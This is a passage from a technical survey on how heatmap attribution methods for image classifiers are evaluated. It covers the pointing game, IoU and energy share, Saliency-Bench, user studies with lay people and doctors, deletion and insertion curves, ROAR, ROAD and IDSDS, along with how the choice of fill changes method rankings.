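The ranking of the pixels can reverse depending on whether the heatmap explains one class alone or compares it with another. Suppose the fur in a photograph adds 2 to the logits of both "husky" and "shih-tzu", while the blue eyes add 1 to "husky" and subtract 1 from "shih-tzu". For "why husky?", the fur scores 2 and the eyes score 1. For "why husky and not shih-tzu?", the scores are based on the difference between the two logits, so the fur scores 0 and the eyes score 2. A user who asks one question and gets the map for the other will think the method has failed.

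Elisha and colleagues also propose four metrics, for different combinations of reference frame and granularity. Each metric blacks out the highlighted pixels in steps, from 10% to 90% of the image, and tracks the probabilities of the classes in the question. They tested the metrics on four networks and three datasets, adapting some of the attribution methods to answer comparative questions. Iterated Integrated Attributions, a relative of Integrated Gradients that three of the four authors had helped to develop, did best throughout. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, all four metrics ranked the five methods in the same order, with Grad-CAM second and Integrated Gradients last. The experiment shows that one can test a heatmap against a specific question, but it gives little evidence that the best method depends on the question.

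## What human-drawn boxes and human judgement can measure

No correct heatmap exists as a reference, so many researchers compare a method's heatmap with a human-drawn outline of the object, or test whether the heatmap helps people with a task.

### Scoring a map by its location

*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) introduced the pointing game:

1. Choose an image and a class that appears in it, and compute the attribution map for that class.
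2. Find the pixel with the highest score.
3. Count a hit if this pixel lies on an annotated object of the class or within 15 pixels of one, and a miss otherwise.
4. Calculate the share of hits for each class, and average over the classes.

The 15-pixel margin compensates for the coarse grid of CAM, but it enlarges small targets disproportionately. A 20 × 20 pixel object becomes a 50 × 50 pixel target, with more than six times the area.

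The pointing game ignores everything except the peak of the map. Wang and colleagues proposed an energy-based version that uses the whole map $L$ and measures how much of it falls inside the annotated box $B$:

$$\text{energy share} = \frac{\sum_{i \in B} L_i}{\sum_i L_i}$$

Overlap tests turn the map into a mask $M$ by keeping the pixels above some threshold, such as half the maximum. They then compute the intersection over union (IoU) with the annotated region $A$:

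$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap A|}{|M \cup A|}$$

Suppose a cow fills 40% of a photograph and its head fills 10%. Four different maps would score as follows:

| The map highlights | Pointing game | Energy share | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole cow | Hit | 100% | 1.00 |
| The head only | Hit | 100% | 0.25 |
| Every pixel equally | Hit 40% of the time | 40% | 0.40 |
| A patch of grass | Miss | 0% | 0 |

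A map that contains no information gets a higher IoU than a precise map of the head. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues had this problem on VOC 2012, a set of photographs with boxes around the objects. Their concentrated maps had the best pointing accuracy of all the methods they compared, 94.7%, but an IoU of only 26%, against 43% for the more diffuse maps of Grad-CAM++. On objects that covered less than a tenth of the image, their maps also had the best IoU.

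### Chance levels and the centre of the image

A random pixel hits the cow 40% of the time, so a pointing accuracy of 40% on such images is no better than chance. Energy shares should likewise be compared with the fraction of the image that the box covers. *IS-CAM* (2020) reports shares between 41.8% and 43.6% for six CAM variants on 2,000 ImageNet images. These maps concentrate on the object fairly well if the boxes cover 20% of the average image, but hardly at all if they cover 40%.

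Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues therefore divide the energy share by the fraction of the image that the object covers, and call the result lift. A uniform map has a lift of 1. Grad-CAM's median energy share was 71.2% on VOC and 3.4% on brain scans, where the tumours cover only a few per cent of the image. Its median lift was 1.53 on VOC and 1.65 on the scans, so relative to chance it did slightly better on the scans. The maximum possible lift depends on the object's size. If the object fills 44.4% of the image, the average on VOC, no map can have a lift above 1/0.444 = 2.25.

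Always pointing at the centre is a harder baseline to beat than pointing at a random pixel, partly because an object can cover the centre without being centred. A square object that covers 40% of a square image has sides 63% as long as the image's, so it covers the centre wherever it lies. One that covers 16% and lies at a random position still covers the centre 44% of the time. Photographers also tend to put their subject in the middle.

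In the 2016 experiments, the centre point scored 69.5% on VOC 2007 and 27.7% on COCO, whose scenes are more crowded. On one network, LRP scored 68.1% on VOC, which is worse than the centre point. On a harder subset, where the objects fill less than a quarter of the image and at least one other class is present, the centre point dropped to 42.6%, while CAM scored 61.9% and the paper's own contrastive method scored 72.3%. *Semantics for Global and Local Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) also found that pointing at the centre was surprisingly accurate.

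### Faithful maps that miss, and unfaithful maps that hit

If a network recognises cows by the grass, a faithful map matches the last row of the table and scores zero on every test. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* may contain a real example. One of its maps highlighted the tap when the class was "sink". The paper treats this as a failure, but taps and sinks usually appear together, so the network may have used the tap to recognise the sink.

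Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suspect something similar in their brain scans. Gliomas and meningiomas, two kinds of tumour, were about the same size, but the maps had a median lift of 1.73 on gliomas and 4.20 on meningiomas. Meningiomas have sharp edges, while gliomas spread into the surrounding tissue and cause swelling outside the annotated area, which the classifier may have learned to use. This is only a hypothesis, since the lift would also be low if the maps were worse on gliomas.

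The opposite error happens when an unfaithful map highlights the object, as Guided Backpropagation's maps usually did in Kavak and Wachinger's comparison. On the brain scans, LayerCAM had the best pointing accuracy of the established methods (30.7%), although its maps depended little on the classifier's weights.

A map that highlights the right spot doesn't show that the prediction is right either. In *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026) compared 1,528 Integrated Gradients maps with boxes that at least two of three radiologists agreed on. Even for correct predictions, no classifier's maps had more than 15.3% of their mass inside the boxes on average. When the classifiers predicted the wrong disease, the maps still highlighted real abnormalities more than chance would explain. A radiologist who checks only whether the map highlights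 something abnormal could therefore approve a wrong diagnosis.

### When location is good evidence

*Ablation Path Saliency* (2022) defends the pointing game as a way to compare methods, though it concedes that the misses may be the most informative cases, because they can reveal that the classifier uses the background. It argues that if existing methods often hit the object, the classifier probably relies on it to a large extent, so frequent misses by a new method need explaining. This assumes that the existing methods do not highlight objects regardless of what the classifier uses, but Guided Backpropagation seems to do so.

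*Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) avoids that assumption by combining the pointing game with a test that alters the image to check whether the map has found regions that matter to the classifier. A map that passes this test but misses the object suggests that the classifier has learned an effective but unexpected cue.

Location is much better evidence when the experimenter controls the context. If the backgrounds in the training data are unrelated to the class, they are of little use to the network, except perhaps as suppressors, so a map that highlights them is probably wrong. The experimenter can also show two classes together, as the grid pointing game does by pasting photographs side by side. A signed map for "elephant" should not give a zebra a high positive score, but an unsigned map might correctly highlight the zebra as strong evidence against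 "elephant".

### Saliency-Bench

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency-Bench*, assembled eight datasets with annotated regions:

| Dataset | Task | Images | Source of the annotated regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender-XAI | Man or woman | 5,000 | Annotators' drawings |
| Environment-XAI | Nature or city | 5,000 | Annotators' drawings |
| Disease-XAI | Lung nodule or none | 5,250 | Up to four radiologists per scan |
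| Cancer-XAI | Pancreatic tumour or none | 361 | A medical student, corrected by a radiologist |
| Security-XAI | Prohibited item or none | 17,654 | Boxes from security inspectors |
| Pet-XAI | 37 breeds | 7,390 | Outline of the animal |
| Action-XAI | 127 activities | 11,511 | Regions from an earlier dataset |
| Object-XAI | 20 kinds of object | 4,318 | Outline of the object |

For the gender and environment datasets, five people marked the regions they thought mattered for the classification, and other evaluators reviewed the drawings. The pet and object datasets reuse existing outlines as a substitute for human explanations. The substitute is loose because someone telling two breeds apart might look only at the ears.

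Zhang and colleagues trained two CNNs on each dataset and tested six attribution methods. RISE had the highest mean IoU on five of the eight datasets with both ResNet-18 and VGG-19. On the two medical datasets, no method exceeded 0.15 with either CNN. But the ranking depends heavily on the metric, as the results for ResNet-18 on Environment-XAI show:

| Method | Mean IoU | Pointing game | Insertion |
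|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Occlusion | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| RISE | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.92 |

Integrated Gradients nearly ties for first on IoU but comes last on the pointing game. Grad-CAM comes first on the pointing game and second to last on IoU.

Saliency-Bench gives no chance level or centre baseline, which makes some of its scores hard to interpret. Grad-CAM's pointing accuracy was only 22% on Object-XAI, which consists of VOC 2012 images, whereas Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues measured 89% on VOC 2012. They used a different network, a different selection of images, and boxes instead of outlines, but the gap is still suspiciously large. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that the healthy and cancerous scans in Cancer-XAI come from different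 sources. A classifier could learn to tell the sources apart, as the COVID-19 detectors did, and a faithful map would then miss the tumour.

### Do heatmaps help people judge a classifier?

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested whether heatmaps help people notice a classifier's mistakes. Their 320 lay participants saw an image with the label and confidence that ResNet-34 gave it, and decided whether the label was correct. One group saw nothing else. The other groups also saw one of the following:

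- a Grad-CAM map
- a map from Extremal Perturbation, an optimised-mask method
- a map from a salient-object detector, a separate network that outlines whatever stands out in the image and ignores the classifier
- the three training images of the predicted class that were most similar to the image according to ResNet-34's features

A third of the images were correctly classified, a third were misclassified, and the team had altered the rest slightly to make the network fail. These are the average accuracies:

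| Shown in addition to the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Salient-object map | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

The heatmaps made little difference on ImageNet, and Extremal Perturbation made people significantly worse at judging dog breeds. Leaving out the altered images and weighting the others by how often each kind occurs in practice gives a more favourable result for ImageNet, with accuracy rising from 84.8% without a heatmap to 88.8% with the best one. Automatically accepting every label above a fixed confidence gives 80.8%. On dog breeds, people with heatmaps did worse than this automatic rule, even on unaltered images.

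Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether people did better on images where the map located the object well. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlation with people's accuracy was 0.22 for IoU and 0.21 for the pointing game, so each score explains less than 5% of the variation in accuracy. For Extremal Perturbation on ImageNet, and for both methods on dogs, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07. The true correlations may be somewhat stronger, because sometimes only two people saw an image with a given map, which makes accuracy per image noisy. Weak correlations also don't show that the scores fail to measure faithfulness, since someone who can't tell two breeds apart may gain nothing even from a perfectly faithful map.

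### What later studies found

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies, 47 of which compared heatmaps with no heatmaps. Of these 47, 55% found a benefit in at least one condition, 70% found no effect in at least one, and 30% found harm. Heatmaps helped most consistently when people had to detect that a classifier was biased. They did not help people understand why a classifier confused two similar species of fox, probably because the maps for correct and incorrect predictions looked almost the same. This is consistent with heatmaps showing where the evidence is but not how the network uses it.

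Studies with doctors largely show the same mixed results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies. Of the 34 that explicitly measured the effect on medical decisions, 23 reported an improvement. Some of these compared doctors who had AI and explanations with doctors who had neither, so the improvement may come from the AI's predictions rather than the explanations.

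The more rigorous studies of heatmaps are less encouraging. In one, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with an accuracy of 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. The improvement from adding the map was not statistically significant. In another, 45 emergency physicians saw Grad-CAM maps during their normal work and did not change their diagnoses. In an experiment with 92 radiologists, heatmaps did not reduce reliance on wrong suggestions, although people had designed those heatmaps by hand.

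*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a much better result. Three radiologists improved from 96.7% to 99.9% when they saw Grad-CAM maps, and read about 25% faster. But they always read the scans without the maps first, so some of the gain may come from seeing the same scans twice.

### The cost of annotation, and what people cannot see

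Drawing regions is slow. At one minute per outline, 100,000 images would take one person about 1,700 hours. Medical images also need specialists. *AutoSIGHT* (2025) warns that less skilled annotators may mark features that an expert would disregard.

Experts disagree too. Suppose two radiologists draw squares of 20 × 20 pixels around the same lesion, one 5 pixels further right and 5 pixels lower than the other. The squares share 225 of the 575 pixels they cover together, an IoU of 0.39. A map that matched one square exactly would score only 0.39 against the other. Benchmarks therefore need a rule for combining annotations, and the rule affects the scores. Disease-XAI, for example, counts a nodule as present if at least half of the radiologists marked it.

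More annotators would make the outlines more reliable, but the outlines would still not show what the network used. Ratings have the same limit. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, 65 graduate students each rated 60 gradient maps on whether the map sufficiently explained the decision and whether it made them trust the classification. They could not tell from what they saw whether a map matched the network. Müller found that people tend to infer that the AI is correct when a map highlights informative regions. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, people did about as well with the salient-object maps, which did not depend on the classifier, as with Grad-CAM.

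## Tests that remove pixels and watch the output

An experimenter can test a map without human judgement by changing the image and running the network again. If the map ranks the pixels correctly, removing the highest-ranked pixels should lower the class score more than removing the lowest-ranked ones. Removing pixels creates a problem, though, because the resulting image is unlike anything the network saw in training.

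### Deletion and insertion curves

Bach and colleagues used an early version of the test on handwritten digits, flipping pixels in order of relevance. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) describes two later versions. Samek and colleagues measured the area over the curve that such a test produces, and Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, measured the area under it. Their deletion test works like this:

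1. Compute the attribution map for the class that the network predicts, and rank the pixels from highest to lowest.
2. Record the probability of that class on the intact image.
3. Replace the next few per cent of the pixels, starting from the top of the ranking, with a fill such as black, and record the probability again.
4. Continue until the whole image is gone.
5. Plot the probability against the fraction removed, and compute the area under the curve (AUC).

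A small area is good, because it means that the probability fell early. Insertion runs in the opposite direction. It starts from an image that consists only of fill and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a large area is good. With $K$ equal steps and $p_k$ for the probability after step $k$,

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{p_{k-1} + p_k}{2}$$

Suppose two maps rank four pieces of an image differently, and deletion gives these probabilities:

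| Pieces removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.275 |
| Map B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.55 |

Map A scores better because its first piece mattered most. However, the areas can be compared only between maps for the same network. If a second network gave half the probability at every step, its deletion scores would halve, but its maps would be no better.

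Petsiuk and colleagues start the insertion test from a blurred image, because on a plain canvas the restored region has a sharp outline, and the network may classify an oval one as a balloon. For deletion, they replace the removed pixels with a constant colour, because a good classifier can infer what is behind a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) notes that the deletion test gives better scores to maps that pick out the decisive regions sharply, while the insertion test favours more diffuse maps, which also restore useful secondary evidence. With a finer grid, the paper's maps improved on deletion from 0.097 to 0.090 but worsened on insertion from 0.402 to 0.340.

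### Lost evidence or a strange image

In one of Petsiuk and colleagues' examples, covering about 4% of the pixels was enough to change the predicted class. Those pixels may have contained the evidence for the original class, or the prediction may have changed because the covered image was unlike the network's training images (the out-of-distribution problem). The curve alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

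Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the problem can be. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour, the accuracy of ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information was still there, but the original network could not use it in that form.

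A deletion score therefore mixes the effect of losing evidence with the effect of unfamiliar input. The second effect can change the ranking of the methods because it depends on the pattern of the holes, and a speckled gradient map produces very different holes from a smooth Grad-CAM map.

### ROAR: train again after removing the pixels

Hooker and colleagues' remedy is ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They compute a map for every training and test image, replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the mean colour, and train new networks from scratch on the altered images. Retraining makes the altered test images similar to those the networks were trained on. The lower the new networks' accuracy, the better the attribution method.

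The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and SmoothGrad all did worse than a random choice of pixels, on all three datasets and at every removal level. The only variants that clearly beat random choice were SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance.

ROAR requires training many networks. The experiments, including those for a variant that keeps the top pixels and removes the rest, used 540 altered datasets with five networks trained on each, for a total of 2,700 networks. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) needed 120 training runs to compare eight methods, and used the small images of CIFAR-10 because ImageNet would have taken too long.

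A more basic objection is that ROAR tests a different network from the one the map explains. Suppose every X-ray of pneumonia has two marks, and the original network uses only the left one. A faithful map highlights the left mark, and ROAR erases it. The retrained network learns to use the right mark, so its accuracy stays the same and the faithful map gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every copy of the information is gone, which is why they test several removal levels. But a faithful map need not rank the unused copy highly, so accuracy may not fall until a very large share of the pixels has been removed.

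The ROAR paper's demonstration on artificial data has a related weakness. Only 4 of the 16 features depend on the label, and the paper used the worst possible ranking, which puts the other 12 first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as features were removed, which the paper counts as an error of the test. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until those 12 features were gone. But the formula that generates the data puts the same noise into all 16 features, so the 12 are suppressor variables, which a linear model uses to cancel the noise in the other four. The test without retraining therefore correctly showed that the original model depended on them, although ROAR also correctly showed that a new model can do without them.

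### Class information leakage

Retraining created another problem, which Rong, Leemann and colleagues identified in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022). A network trained on images with holes can learn from the shape of the holes, which they call class information leakage. In their example, the classes are "object on the left" and "object on the right". A good map highlights the object, so ROAR cuts it out, leaving a hole on the same side. The new network classifies every image correctly from the position of the hole, so the good map gets the worst possible score.

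They separate the effects with mutual information, written $I(A; B)$, which measures how much one learns about $B$ from knowing $A$. If $C$ is the class, $M$ the mask that marks the removed pixels and $x'$ the altered image,

$$I(x'; C) = I(x'; C \mid M) + I(M; C) - I(M; C \mid x')$$

The left side is the information the retrained network can exploit, so it determines the ROAR score. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixel values, which the test is supposed to measure. The second is the information in the shape of the mask. The third corrects for the second, but vanishes if the mask can be reconstructed from the altered image. A constant fill makes the mask easy to reconstruct. Rong and colleagues trained a small network to spot the filled pixels, and it made almost no errors.

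They then trained classifiers on the masks alone, without pixel values. On CIFAR-10, masks from Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad gave almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for the full images, so the shape of the removed regions was nearly as informative about the class as the images were.

Leakage keeps accuracy from falling as pixels are removed. This makes a method look bad if the test removes the most relevant pixels first, because accuracy should then fall, and good if it removes the least relevant first, because accuracy should then stay high. That pattern fits the results for Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad, which ranked worst of four related methods in the first kind of test and best in the second.

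### ROAD: fill the holes less conspicuously

ROAD, for "remove and debias", is Rong and colleagues' solution. Instead of a constant colour, each missing pixel gets a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

$$x_{i,j} = \frac{1}{6} \sum_{\text{4 direct}} x + \frac{1}{12} \sum_{\text{4 diagonal}} x$$

If the direct neighbours are all 0.6 and the diagonal ones are all 0.3, the pixel becomes 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. Where neighbouring pixels are missing too, the software solves their equations together. It then adds a little random noise to keep a network from recognising the filled pixels by their exact averages.

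The new fill made the results much more consistent. These are the rank correlations between different ways of scoring the same eight attribution methods, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation:

| Comparison | Constant fill | Interpolated fill |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first against least relevant first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| The same, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
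| With against without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With against without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

ROAD skips retraining because it now hardly changes the ranking. The score therefore describes the original network again, and scoring one method took 33 seconds, compared with 3,903 for ROAR.

Consistent tests aren't necessarily correct, since they can share an error. AttributionLab sets a network's weights by hand and measures how far such scores differ from a known answer. The interpolation also works best when the removed pixels are scattered. If they form one large block, the fill is a smooth patch with a visible outline, which the network wasn't trained on.

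### Blurring a map improves its score

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a bias in both ROAR and ROAD. They blurred attribution maps before scoring them. Blurring uses only the map, so by the data processing inequality it cannot add information about the network. But it improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons using ROAR and 78 of 81 using ROAD.

The reason is probably the shape of the holes. Song and colleagues removed the same share of each bird photograph in two ways that ignore the network, as scattered random pixels or as one random rectangle, and then retrained:

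| Share removed | Accuracy, scattered pixels | Accuracy, one rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

A network can reconstruct much of the picture between scattered holes but not inside a large one. ROAR would therefore rank an uninformative map that removes a large block far above one that removes scattered pixels. Hooker and colleagues noticed that the two methods that scored best, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed scattered pixels. Those two methods' high scores may be partly due to the shape of the holes.

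The blurring experiment is harder to interpret than the rectangle experiment. A blurred map can't contain more information than the original, but it may still rank regions better, just as averaging repeated measurements reduces noise. Song and colleagues also give a theoretical example that avoids this ambiguity. An image has two pixels, the first of which is the label, and the map highlights one or the other depending on the model. Replacing this map with a fixed one that always ranks the first pixel highest improves the ROAR score, even though the fixed map contains no information about the model.

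### IDSDS: one patch at a time

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, avoid both leakage and unfamiliar holes by letting chance decide which pixels disappear during training. Their in-domain single-deletion score (IDSDS) works as follows:

1. Divide every image into 16 patches in a 4 × 4 grid.
2. Fine-tune the network, that is, continue its training for a while, on images of which half are intact and half have one randomly chosen patch blanked out.
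3. For a test image, blank each patch in turn and record how far the logit of the target class drops.
4. Compute the attribution map of the intact image and add up the scores in each patch.
5. Rank the patches by attribution and by logit drop, and compute the Spearman correlation $r$ between the two rankings.
6. Average the correlations over all test images.

With $P_m$ for the pixels of patch $m$ and $x_n^{(m)}$ for image $n$ without that patch,

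$$\text{IDSDS} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} r\Big( \Big\langle \sum_{i \in P_m} R^c_i(x_n) \Big\rangle_m , \; \big\langle f_c(x_n) - f_c(x_n^{(m)}) \big\rangle_m \Big)$$

The score runs from −1 (opposite rankings) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical rankings). Here is an example with four patches:

| Patch | Attribution | Rank | Logit drop | Rank | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
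| A | 5 | 1 | 2.0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 1.0 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 4 | 0.1 | 4 | 0 |

The squared differences $d_m^2$ add up to 2, so

$$r = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_m d_m^2}{P(P^2 - 1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{4 \times 15} = 0.8$$

The map ranks B and C in the wrong order but is otherwise right. The score depends only on the order of the attributions, not their size, so attributions of 500, 3, 2 and 0 would also get 0.8.

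Leakage cannot occur because the position of the blank patch does not depend on the class or the map. The network was also fine-tuned on images with blank patches in every position, in the same proportion to intact images as in the test. IDSDS uses one fine-tuned network for all attribution methods, whereas ROAR trains new ones for each. Because a rank correlation does not depend on the scale of the logits, IDSDS can compare maps from different networks.

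The fine-tuned network is still not quite the network someone wanted to explain. Hesse and colleagues measured how much fine-tuning changed ResNet-50. Its accuracy rose from 76.12% to 76.92% on intact images, and from 41.94% to 53.97% with the most damaging patch blanked out. The probabilities that the two versions gave the target class differed by 0.049 on average, compared with 0.133 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16. The versions are evidently similar, though the comparison doesn't rule out that they use some features differently.

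### What IDSDS found for 23 methods

The table shows scores for 19 attribution methods on ResNet-50. The second column uses the same test without fine-tuning, and the third uses an incremental deletion test with 32 steps. Higher scores are better in all three columns.

| Method | IDSDS | Without fine-tuning | Incremental deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, random-noise baseline | 0.255 | 0.261 | 0.198 |
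| Grad-CAM | 0.236 | 0.342 | 0.537 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.236 | 0.342 | 0.537 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.213 | 0.319 | 0.528 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.196 | 0.208 | 0.162 |
| LayerCAM | 0.192 | 0.302 | 0.523 |
| RISE | 0.131 | 0.192 | 0.480 |
| Plain gradient, absolute values | 0.127 | 0.183 | 0.196 |
| Integrated Gradients, random-noise baseline, absolute values | 0.125 | 0.209 | 0.273 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline, absolute values | 0.111 | 0.174 | 0.264 |
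| Input×Gradient, absolute values | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.242 |
| Grad-CAM++ with SmoothGrad | 0.102 | 0.220 | 0.510 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.075 | 0.168 | 0.395 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad, absolute values | 0.073 | 0.164 | 0.286 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.070 | 0.056 | 0.124 |
| Input×Gradient with SmoothGrad, absolute values | 0.065 | 0.155 | 0.274 |
| RISE, random-noise fill | 0.065 | 0.119 | 0.412 |
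| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.049 | 0.090 | 0.224 |
| Input×Gradient with SmoothGrad | −0.005 | −0.006 | 0.188 |

The other four methods work only on particular networks. BagNet-33 and B-cos ResNet-50, two networks designed to produce their own explanations, scored 0.797 and 0.314. On ViT-B/16, a transformer, a version of LRP tied for first with Integrated Gradients, and a method that follows the transformer's attention weights ranked in the middle.

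The best general-purpose method reaches only 0.255, so the maps predict the effect of blanking a patch rather poorly. BagNet's high score is less impressive because the model classifies an image by adding up evidence from small regions that it processes separately, so blanking one region removes roughly that region's share of the evidence and little else.

Fine-tuning changed the ranking only moderately (the correlation between the first two columns is 0.89), but it changed which method ranked first. The CAM methods lead both tests that use unfamiliar images, and Integrated Gradients leads IDSDS. SmoothGrad-Squared, one of the top methods under ROAR, made Integrated Gradients worse here.

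Hesse and colleagues found that discarding the sign of the attributions by taking absolute values improved every gradient-based method under incremental deletion but hurt the better ones under IDSDS. They suggest that the sign matters for small changes to the image and the size for large ones. This is supported by their finding that the signed versions scored best when the maps were recomputed after every deletion step. The result also partly reflects the design of IDSDS. If blanking a patch raises the logit, its drop is negative and the patch belongs at the bottom of the ranking, but an unsigned map can put it there only by chance.

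Network design consistently affected scores. Most methods scored higher on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, and lower on ViT-B/16. Scores were lower for deeper ResNets, and higher when the maps explained the logit instead of the probability.

### What a single deletion can't show

IDSDS compares patches, each 56 × 56 pixels on a 224 × 224 image, so it doesn't measure whether a map highlights the right part of a patch. With 64 smaller patches, the ranking of the methods stayed similar (a correlation of 0.90), but most scores fell to between 0 and 0.06, too close together to be useful. The Spearman correlation also gives the order of unimportant patches as much weight as the order of important ones, so a few nearly irrelevant patches in arbitrary order can lower a good map's score.

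A more serious limit is that IDSDS removes only one patch at a time. If either of a dog's ears is enough for the classifier and the ears lie in different patches, IDSDS counts both as irrelevant and rates Shapley values lower for dividing the classifier's score between them.

The reference ranking is in effect an occlusion map, so occlusion with the same patches and fill would score exactly 1 for any network. IDSDS therefore tests attributions only against the effect of removing one patch while all the others are present. Hesse and colleagues accept this because, they argue, any explanation simplifies the network and no single simplification is the correct one.

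### The fill reorders the methods

Every test of this kind has to replace the removed pixels with something, called a fill here. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet-50 using 11 fills, including black, the mean colour, noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods changed so much with the fill that a researcher could choose a fill to favour a particular method.

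They prove that this happens even for linear models. If removal sets a pixel to zero, Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients, RISE and occlusion get the best possible deletion scores. If removal adds uniform noise, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad do. In the investment example, setting an investment to zero removes its whole contribution, which is larger for the first investment. Adding a random amount changes the result in proportion to the gradient, which is larger for the second.

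Insertion rankings were much more stable, but for a bad reason: a map scores well on insertion mostly by quickly turning a strange image into a recognisable one. Picard and colleagues used the network's own features to measure the distance from each altered image to the nearest training image. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from images far outside the training distribution, while most of the deletion score came from fairly normal ones.

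The fill that replaces removed pixels should remove information without making the image look strange, and none of the usual fills does both well. A generative model can fill the gap realistically, but it may restore the evidence that the test removed. Suppose a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them. The map correctly highlights the snow and the test removes it, but the generative model fills the gap with more snow to match the rest of the scene. The network's output then changes little, so the correct map gets a poor score.

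Picard and colleagues propose a fill made for the network under test. They search for an image that produces zero activation in the layer before the logits, while keeping the mix of coarse and fine detail typical of photographs. This fill offered a better compromise than the other ten fills. Using it makes the scores more credible, but does not show that the resulting ranking of methods is right.

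IDSDS is much less sensitive to the fill. Switching from zeros to random noise or a blur left its ranking almost unchanged, with correlations of 0.99 and 0.96. In each case the network had trained on that fill, which suggests that much of the instability in other tests comes from unfamiliar images. However, the comparison covered only three fills, and IDSDS replaces just a sixteenth of the image.

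### Removal tests on breast MRI

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* repeated the deletion test on breast scans with several fills and a transformer that sorts them into "no lesion", "benign" and "malignant". A transformer also allows a cleaner kind of removal, attention masking, which excludes a patch from the computation without painting over it. These are the areas under the deletion curve for a random order and three of the methods (lower is better):

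| Removal | Random order | Gradient Attention Rollout | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, far below the normal range | 0.355 | 0.346 | 0.347 | 0.358 |
| White, far above the normal range | 0.409 | 0.342 | 0.332 | 0.383 |
| Lowest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.327 | 0.323 | 0.388 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

With black patches, removing tissue at random hurts the prediction almost as much as removing the tissue that Grad-CAM highlights. The extreme pixel values disrupt the network wherever they are, so the test can hardly distinguish a good map from no map. Attention masking distinguishes them clearly. The study also stresses that the order of the two best methods depends on the type of removal, but the evidence for this is much weaker because their confidence intervals overlap in every row.

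The paper's other warning is about maps that explain no particular class, which methods based on attention alone usually produce. Averaging the Grad-CAM maps of the three classes into one worsened the deletion score under attention masking from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the 0.512 of a random order. Comparing class-specific maps with maps that explain no particular class may therefore mostly measure whether a method targets a particular class. All these results come from 116 test scans and a classifier with 57% accuracy, so the exact numbers may not carry over to better classifiers.

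### Maps made for the test

One can search directly for the map that maximises a removal score. Zhang and McMillan (2025) did this in *Beyond Output Faithfulness* to find out what kind of map scores highest on insertion. For each image, their method optimises five nested masks that keep between 10% and 90% of the picture and make the target logit as high as possible, then averages the masks to produce the map.

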